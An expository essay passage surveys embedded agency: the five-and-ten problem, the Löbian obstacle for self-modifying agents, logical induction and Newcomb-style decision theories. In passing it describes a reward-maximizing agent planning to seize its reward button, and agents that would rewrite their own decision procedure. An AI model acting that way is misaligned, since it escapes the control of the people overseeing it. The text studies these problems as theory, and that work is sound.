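Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Emmy's proof system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Then Emmy's search finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, she takes the five.
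3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The last line is □P → P. By Löb's theorem the system therefore proves P, and Emmy finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and P is true, since Emmy never takes the ten. She mistakenly treats P as information about the ten's value, but its second half is true only because she doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't correct it, because the proof contains no error.

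The program as written favours the five, because it looks for a reason to take the five and falls back on the ten. If the bills were swapped in the program, Emmy would take the ten for an equally bad reason. A fairer program would accept the first proof it found about both bills and take the better one according to that proof. In this universe it would take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is a spurious one that skips the analysis.

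Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. The expected utility formula uses P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action, which is usually defined as P(o and a) / P(a). If Emmy is certain that she will take the five, the probability that she takes the ten is 0, so P(o | a) for taking the ten is 0/0.

One of several repairs researchers have tried is to let Emmy doubt her hardware, so that no action has probability zero. But if she nearly always takes the left-hand path and thinks she would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits, she will expect going right to be disastrous, because she will be imagining how she would act with damaged circuits. The probabilities are well defined but useless for deciding whether to go right.

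Another repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at moments it cannot predict and learns from what happens. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) mentions a counterpart for agents that use proofs, the "chicken rule", under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Suppose Emmy applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her program. If she steals only while exploring, the interviewer may be as unable to foresee the theft as she is, or may forgive it as a freak event. Emmy would then learn that stealing is profitable, although no one who can read her program would hire her if she stole as a policy.

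A third repair has Emmy reason in a proof system whose axioms do not include her own program. The system can then no longer infer what she does when she finds a proof, so the argument fails at its second step. This repair gets Emmy her ten dollars, but it makes her more like Alexei because, as a commenter in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed, it restores the barrier between the decision process and everything else.

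Unlimited computing power does not explain the whole problem, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He also showed that it allows such agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving things about one another.

People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who is sure of taking it may think "I'd have to be blind to take the five". That is an odd belief about the alternative, but it does no harm because the five still looks worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet formalized.

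### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. If the parent could work out in advance everything its child would do, the child would be no smarter than the parent, so the parent has to trust the child's way of deciding. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on it by Fallenstein and Soares, who wanted an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions far surpass it.

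Suppose a parent acts only when it has proved, in a system T, that the action is safe, and it designs a faster child that follows the same rule with the same T. The parent knows that the child will open a dam only after proving S, "opening the dam is safe". To conclude from this that opening the dam will be safe, the parent needs T to prove □S → S, which says that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves S. The parent can therefore approve only actions it could have proved safe by itself, which defeats the purpose of building a faster child. If T did prove □S → S for every S, it would prove every S, including that opening the dam during a flood is safe.

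The parent can avoid the problem by giving its child a weaker system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then be mathematically weaker than the last, and eventually an agent could not trust any successor it built.

In their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that would approve of successors like themselves, as one tile follows another across a floor. They found two constructions, both with strange side effects. The first uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next if a certain condition holds. For a system based on ordinary arithmetic, the condition might be that a particular number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The system can check this for any given number but cannot prove it for all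 numbers, which lets the construction avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The side effect is that the first system proves that some number does encode such a proof, so the agent can trust its successors but also believes that set theory is inconsistent.

The second construction adds a symbol k for a number whose value the agent cannot determine. While k is above zero, the parent may trust its child's proofs, but each act of trust lowers k by one. We can show from outside the system that k may be as large as we like, so the line of successors can be any length. Nobody has a good account of what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number.

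An agent can also trust its future self too much. Suppose it must press a button at some point, and each day it may leave the task to its future self. If it trusts that self merely because they are the same agent, it can put the task off every day and never press the button. A satisfactory theory must avoid this procrastination paradox as well as the Löbian obstacle. *Vingean Reflection*, a participant's list of open problems after a MIRI workshop, reports that the existing solutions were "by no means satisfactory", but that their flaws were harder to see because they handled both examples. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still described the results as limited to a few kinds of decision procedure, such as settling for any outcome above a threshold.

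*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must already believe its own logic is sound in order to act on any proof, even though it cannot prove this, and that the obstacle disappears once the agent extends the same belief to other agents' proofs. Mathematicians treat each other's work this way. But the agent then approves its successors on a belief it has not proved, and it needs some other reason not to trust a successor that will always postpone the task.

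A later theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports it, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its initial beliefs are coherent and it knows all their logical consequences. Emmy cannot meet the second condition, which the page then tries to relax. If the agent can be wrong by some amount about what its future self will judge best, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, so it becomes exact only if learning drives the error to zero.

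### Agents that model one another

Emmy's world may also contain agents as capable as she is. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither will ever finish. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so two AIXIs that met would each lack a correct hypothesis about the other. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An ordinary oracle cannot answer such questions about machines that consult it. Their reflective oracle can, because it may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a paradox. Suppose a machine asks whether it is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer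 is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer will be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as wrong.

Agents with a reflective oracle can treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment, which removes one of the separations between agent and environment that AIXI assumes. They still need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

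Wyeth and Hutter examined a simpler repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions with the same mixture of programs it uses to predict its observations. People had assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the agent can fail to learn some action sequences chosen by an adversary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that the agent's own behaviour may fall outside the class of hypotheses it considers. The paper then uses reflective oracles to construct a class that avoids this problem, and uses that class to define a universally intelligent agent that is part of its world.

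### Is a list of problems a protective belt?

Lakatos's protective belt consists of hypotheses that scientists can blame when a prediction fails, as astronomers blamed the list of known planets when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Nothing in Demski and Garrabrant's survey can play this role. A question such as "How should an agent reason about an action it won't take?" is neither true nor false, so researchers can't blame it for a failed prediction.

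Researchers have also revised the list of problems without any refutation. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gave logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection separate headings. Demski and Garrabrant made logical uncertainty part of world-modelling and Vingean reflection part of robust delegation, and they gave subsystem alignment its own heading. They describe this as largely a "refactoring", the programmer's word for reorganizing code without changing what it does.

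The objection is right about the list, but the proposed solutions are hypotheses that can be false. One is that an agent that explores at random will learn what its actions would bring about, and the security guard case shows that this sometimes fails. Another, which Wyeth and Hutter tested, is that AIXI becomes an embedded agent if it predicts its own actions. Combined with the ideal agent, each hypothesis implies that some modified agent will do well in some situation. When researchers found a counterexample, they dropped or limited the proposal and kept looking for a theory. These proposals are the protective belt. The list is closer to what Lakatos called a record of anomalies, which researchers keep but set aside until their method gives them a reason to take one up.

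A sceptic could object that the anomalies are artificial, since no chatbot has trouble choosing between five dollars and ten. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future machines to take the five either. For them the example exposes a confusion in current ideas about agency, and they present the research as an "intellectual puzzle", so a machine that takes the ten is no evidence against them. The reply is fair, because a theory of choice that cannot explain why ten dollars is better than five is incomplete. But it also means that the anomalies come from the theory alone, and researchers can check a repair only against other thought experiments.

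### An anomaly to postpone, or a blow to the core?

On the more favourable reading, researchers are refining the ideal agent one simplification at a time, as Newton refined his model of the solar system. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. Some repairs fit this reading. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should predict the outcome of each plan and evaluate it with its current utility function, instead of trying to collect a reward signal. A plan to seize the reward button then scores badly, because the current function values what the programmers wanted, not button presses. The agent still maximizes expected utility, although writing the utility function is hard.

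Part of AIXI's method of prediction also survives. If one of its hypotheses starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total prediction error, measured by log loss, will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than ten bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. This holds even if none of its hypotheses is true. The known guarantees about AIXI's actions, however, require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

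The other repairs fit less well. The barrier in the five-and-ten problem makes the agent ignorant of its own program, reflective oracles require unlimited computing power, and the theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport requires logical omniscience. Each removes one difference between Alexei and Emmy by keeping another. That would be acceptable if researchers could later combine the repairs, as astronomers combined their corrections to Newton's first model, but none includes a method for combining it with the others.

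The less favourable reading is that the ideal agent isn't even well defined for an agent like Emmy. To choose the action with the highest expected utility, an agent needs a function that gives each action a value. Alexei has one, because his game turns button presses into pictures. Emmy has only a world in which she will take one action and not the others. Demski and Garrabrant write that nobody can yet say what optimization is in this case "without making major type errors". In programming, a type error means giving an operation the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a name.

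This defect is more serious than a simplification. A model in which a planet circles a fixed sun gives a definite orbit that is slightly wrong. For an agent certain to take the five, the expected utility of taking the ten is 0/0, which is undefined and so approximates nothing. More thinking time wouldn't help the proof-searching Emmy either, because she goes wrong only when she searches for long enough.

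The less favourable reading is right to reject expected utility as a procedure for an embedded agent, but it goes too far if it also rejects expected utility as a standard. A designer outside the five-and-ten problem can try different programs in Emmy's place and see that those that take the ten get more money. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined embedded intelligence in roughly this way in 2012, by imagining a designer who chooses which agent to place in the world. Demski and Garrabrant object that such a designer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, a division Emmy would have to make from the inside. Their objection is a good reason to think the standard cannot tell Emmy how to choose, but it gives the people who build the first such agent no reason to abandon the standard, since they do stand outside the agent.

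Embedded agency also leaves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem intact, because the theorem contains no rule for deciding which lottery an action amounts to. Embedded agency shows that the field needs such a rule and that the obvious ones fail. The rule belongs in the protective belt because it links the theory to agents in the world. The decision theories that compete over Newcomb's problem are rival proposals for this rule.

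Embedded agency does not threaten the simple-laws belief, because anyone looking for a theory of Emmy already expects there to be one. It is more of a threat to the sharper version of the core, which rules out knowingly choosing a plan that is worse by all the agent's own standards. Emmy satisfies this principle when she takes the five, because by her own proofs the ten is worth nothing. To exclude her choice, the principle would have to require her to compare the plans correctly, and nobody can yet say what a correct comparison is when she will certainly not carry out one of the plans.

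## What does logical induction repair?

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorem about self-modification holds only for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real reasoner has it. The condition comes from probability theory, whose laws require an agent to give every provable statement probability 1.

### Why probability requires omniscience

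Suppose we know a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we only need time to do the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call the second case logical uncertainty and argue that probability theory does not allow for it. By one of the theory's laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

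Betting arguments have the same problem. A Dutch book is supposed to guarantee a loss only for people who break the laws of probability, but a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who knows less mathematics than he does. A customer who gives some theorem a 60% chance will sell him, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true, which the bookmaker already knows it is.

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherent probabilities for mathematical sentences, which are the beliefs of someone with infinite time to think. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the law should bind reasoners only after they have proved that A implies B, but this leaves open what they should believe before then. In 2013 Hutter and others defined a probability distribution over sentences with many attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Demski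 proved that no program can even approximate it.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price in a market with three parts:

1. *Prices.* On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. *Proofs.* A slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list each day, as mathematicians might file computer-checked proofs in a database.
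3. *Traders.* A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the reasoner's prices. Its daily running time may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Most sentences are undecided on any given day, so it isn't obvious what a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that does not contradict, by simple logic, the theorems listed so far, and they value the trader's holdings under each. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

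Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem reaches the list on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the list contains the theorem "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

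### How to set the prices

A trader's order can depend on the day's prices, so the market must set prices that take account of how traders will respond to them. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a trader should buy it; otherwise χ is false and a trader should sell it. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price will make it stop trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

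Their algorithm has three components:

1. *The market maker* finds prices that a single trader cannot profit from. Imagine a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. By a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs a full dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain. The market maker searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, or less than a dollar in total.
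2. *The budgeter* scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars.
3. *The trading firm* combines all efficient traders into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and gives trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm's losses can never exceed $2. If trader 3 could make unlimited profits on a budget of $5, the firm would collect 1/256 of them, and its profits would be unlimited too.

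Each day, the market maker sets prices against the trading firm. The firm never gains as much as a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### The price of a remote digit

If nobody has calculated the n-th digit of π, 10 cents seems a fair price for "the n-th digit of π is a 7". But a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n, so by day n some traders can know the answer, and for large n they force the price close to $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Its usual version gives 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 it gives a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. A trader can easily write the sentence down but has far too little time to check it.

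Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient trader can predict which. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares in sentence after sentence, pay out a dollar on a tenth of them, and gain an average of 5 cents each. To limit its risk, it would have to wait for deduction to settle some digits before selling more, but it has unlimited time. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could make the same profit by buying. The price of the n-th such sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. That sentence's price then stays near 10 cents until deduction reaches the digit and moves the price to $0 or $1.

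The argument depends on the digits being hard to predict, which nobody has proved. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, know of no result on whether a program can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If there were a fast enough method, some trader would use it and the prices would come to reflect its predictions.

### What else follows from the criterion

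The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0, so the standard theory still describes where the reasoning ends. Sentences that nobody can prove or refute end up strictly between $0 and $1. If the price of one sank to zero, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in total, but would hold ever more shares that might each be worth a dollar.

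Prices can also reflect a pattern long before anyone proves it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. Running the program proves the result for any one input, but these proofs soon become impossibly long. Because the sentences are easy to write, the day-n price of "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 add up to about $1, even while nothing indicates which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

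A logical inductor is well calibrated. In the long run, about 80% of the sentences it prices near 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is all true or all false depending on whether some remote digit of π is even, with a different digit for each block. The fair price of every sentence is 50 cents. But the fourth block contains 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences, so at that point the proportion of true ones is either above 90% or below 10%.

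Some of the sentences are about the inductor's own prices. The price of χ approaches 50 cents and stays so close to it that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. The inductor also comes to trust its later prices. Conditional on a sentence costing more than 95 cents on some later day, its price today is at least about 95 cents, even if its unconditional price is low.

This bears on the Löbian obstacle, in which a parent that relies on proof cannot trust a child that relies on the same proof system. The inductor avoids the obstacle because its trust is probabilistic and has a slightly blurred threshold. Consider a sentence asserting that its own price tomorrow will be below 50 cents. Given that tomorrow's price will be exactly 50 cents, today's price is close to zero, because the sentence would then be false. Given only that tomorrow's price will be extremely close to 50 cents, today's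 price is about 50 cents. The inductor also comes to trust the consistency of the theory it reasons in, unlike the tiling agents that had to believe set theory inconsistent. But the theorem is about predictions, and approving a successor also requires judging what the successor will do. The inductor also doesn't need to know that it is the program whose prices it trusts.

### The limits

The algorithm is too slow to be useful. Each day it simulates a longer list of traders, then searches for suitable prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can predict how long a theorem will take to reach a given price, such as 99 cents. If one existed, a program could decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which logicians know is impossible. The program would search for a proof while checking whether the sentence had missed the deadline for some price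 below $1. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1.

The guarantees also barely constrain beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. So no finite record of a reasoner's beliefs could show that it is not a logical inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

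No computable method can become coherent in the limit and also meet Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim become certain of the claim. If a program runs forever but no proof of this exists, an inductor's price for "this program never halts" will not approach $1, however long the program is observed to run.

Logical induction also gives no account of action. Nobody can direct the algorithm to think about a particular question because a decision depends on it. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about what would follow from something false, which an agent needs to evaluate actions it won't take. Suppose an agent relies on the market to choose repeatedly between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the traders with the most weight at the start underprice the ten, the agent may take the five forever, because nobody ever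 settles a bet about what the ten would have brought. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds that such an agent may prefer to rewrite itself to use a different decision theory.

### A weaker bookmaker

The anomaly arose from assuming that rational beliefs are the ones nobody can exploit and that the exploiter may know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the first assumption and revised the second, so the revision belongs to the protective belt. Less obviously, they also stopped counting finite losses. On the day its prices are all zero, an inductor sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing, a sure loss that the classical argument forbids.

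Hacking's repair removed the contradiction but added little else. The new repair gives definite answers where there were none, such as 10 cents for the remote digit. *Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner uncertain about logic. Some go back to Carnap, whose inductive logic Lakatos judged to be degenerating. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two of these properties, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and then proved that ten more follow. No earlier proposal had all twelve. Demski's 2012 method, for example, was computable and became coherent in the limit, but it was not guaranteed to learn patterns ahead of proof.

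These results are novel in Worrall's sense, since the definition of the criterion contains nothing about calibration or the digits of π. They are still weaker evidence than the prediction of Neptune, because Garrabrant and his colleagues had already been working on statistical patterns and on coherence among statements not yet proved, and knew what they wanted a criterion to imply. Self-trust is more impressive because it depends on the traders' continuity, which was included in the definition to guarantee that suitable prices exist.

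The result also supports the belief in simple laws, because one short criterion has so many consequences. A sceptic can reply that the criterion is simple only because the algorithm that meets it tries everything. Sceptics made the same point about matrix multiplication, where the short method is the slow one, and logical induction does not resolve the objection.

### What researchers have built on it

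Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their algorithm would lead to practical methods, though they did not intend it for use itself. They had a precedent in Solomonoff's uncomputable theory, whose central idea was taken up in methods that combine many predictors. Most of the later work has been theoretical. LessWrong's *Logical Induction*, an index of posts on the subject, includes Kosoy's measure-theoretic generalization from 2017 and two posts by Demski on "market logic" from November 2025. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way for an agent to form expectations about an unfamiliar program before the agent can prove anything about it.

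*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) turned the idea into a test of language models by limiting the number of statements a trader may combine instead of its running time. Unlike the original criterion, the test can detect a failure in a particular model on a particular day. Dragonevskiy expects failures because even a model that predicts text perfectly can give the same answer different probabilities depending on the style of the prompt. Suppose half the texts on some question come from an author who answers yes and half from an author with a different style who answers no. If a prompt in either author's style makes that author 70% likely, the model will put "yes" at 70% after a prompt in the first style and at 30% after one in the second. A trader can sell a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes for 70 cents, buy the same contract for 30 and keep 40 cents whatever the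 answer is. More training text will not help, because the model's predictions are already perfect.

Dragonevskiy found that a trader could make a sure profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, either by asking a question in two formats or by having the model price a statement and its negation. Training a model against such a trader cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until he added a term that rewarded calibration. In every run, the improvement also spread to a pattern more complex than those in training, which his theory implied should not happen. The largest model was nearly impossible to exploit, partly because it was almost certain of most of its answers, right or wrong.

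Oesterheld and colleagues extended the approach from belief to choice. Their agent faces a series of decisions and consults hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

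Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment or a ticket worth the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, so its promise is always met. Another recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than ½, and the ticket's average payoff exceeds this if the digits are unpredictable. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least the larger of the two promises. To earn that much, the agent has to take the ticket when the payment is below ½ and the payment when it is above ½.

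The agent can also handle a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot. Option a₀ pays ½, and option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose and would prefer the other, so no such agent can exist. The new agent learns to take a₀ and to expect ½. But it considers only the current round's reward, and the theory defines no reward for an option the agent did not take.

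## What does the work on decision theory repair?

The expected utility formula uses the probability of each outcome given an action, but it doesn't define "given". For the delivery robot choosing between the bridge and the ring road, every sensible reading of "given" leads to the same choice. The readings can lead to different choices when something else has predicted the robot's decision, and decision theorists have disagreed for half a century about which reading to use.

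### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Earlier, a predictor who gets 99% of such choices right put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and otherwise left it empty. She has since left.

Suppose "given" has its usual meaning in probability theory. Taking only B is then strong evidence that B is full:

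- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Choosing by these figures means following evidential decision theory. The predictor does not have to be very accurate, since even at 50.1% taking one box is worth $501,000 and taking both is worth $500,000.

Causal decision theorists object that the choice can't change what is already in box B. Let p be the probability that B is full. Taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the causal agent takes both boxes. The predictor has nearly always foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

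Evidential decision theory also has an embarrassing case, the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss in *Functional Decision Theory*. An arterial defect gives people both a love of smoking and a 99% chance of fatal cancer. People without it have a 1% chance, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, the evidential value of smoking is $207,000 and that of abstaining is $794,000. The evidential agent therefore abstains, although abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. The causal agent smokes and is $1,000 better off. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent that has noticed its own craving already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. But the same reasoning can lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in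 Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula that both camps share as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here x is what the agent has observed, and the arrow stands for "if I do a, then o". Evidential theorists read the arrow as conditional probability, and causal theorists read it as what the act would bring about. "Maximize expected utility" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the arrow means.

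### Why the question matters for AI

People seldom meet anyone who can predict them with 99% accuracy, but a program is easy to copy, run in advance and read. Suppose two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent reasons that defecting earns it an extra $1,000 whatever its twin does. Its twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin as the predictor.

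*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents will often be in something like this position. Users have reason to pick one of the few most capable models, so the agents on both sides of a negotiation may run on the same model. Even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

Self-modification is another reason. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a causal agent will sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing causes the million to appear. By the same reasoning, a causal agent that can rewrite itself will stop using causal decision theory for future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a theory whose followers would replace it at the first opportunity can't be the right account of an ideal agent. Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency and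 call it rational, but that answer is less satisfying for anyone who wants to know which agents will build successors like themselves.

### Updateless decision theory

Evidential agents are also inconsistent over time, as a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging shows. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid the $100 after heads. When the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, since the $10,000 is no longer available. But *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that either agent would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, when the arrangement was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Like the hyperbolic discounter, each can foresee that it will abandon its own plan.

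According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posed the puzzle in March 2009 and Wei Dai responded that August. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai imagines being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, consisting of all the AI's memories and observations, and returns an output. Dai treats each possible world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. For each possible output, the agent considers how all these programs would turn out if S returned it on input X, then picks the output with the best results overall. The choice affects every program that calls S or another routine that must logically give the same answer, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

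The agent is called "updateless" because it never deletes the worlds that its observations rule out. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If S answers "heads" by paying, the agent ends with nothing in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 in both, so it pays. The predictor can be fairly inaccurate, because paying is worthwhile if it raises her chance of predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

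Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red and is scored on accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red balls among those left, as an agent that updates would. The two approaches differ only when the agent's output on one observation affects worlds in which it observes something else. In those cases the updateless agent, like the infra-Bayesian one, breaks Gustafsson's rule about unreachable options.

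Dai left open how the agent should estimate the logical consequences of its output and how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. For the first, he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine". A comment under the post describes another difficulty, in which two people each design an AI, and the AIs will play one Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. If both designers would defect in such a game themselves, they seem to want AIs that defect too, and it is unclear what the new theory implies.

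### Functional decision theory

By then Yudkowsky was working on a similar idea. He and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent would both take one box and smoke, which neither causal nor evidential agents do. A functional agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome, considering how everything that depends on that output would change with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a working model of the agent in her head, so her prediction is like the second calculator's answer. When the agent imagines taking one box, it also imagines that she predicted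 this. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion computes nothing about the agent's decision, so when the agent imagines smoking, it does not imagine the lesion being any different.

They also describe a case that defeats both older theories. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a lift into the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect a lie 99% of the time. Once in the city, causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay. Knowing this in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. A functional agent pays. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver is equally likely to misjudge payers and non-payers, an agent that would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one that would not can expect to lose $990,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein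 and Soares, 2020) brought the theory into a leading philosophy journal and gave new counterexamples to its rivals. In one of them, the best action is worse than another whatever the causal background.

The functional and updateless theories are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares state functional decision theory for single actions but prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation.

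### Cooperation by proof

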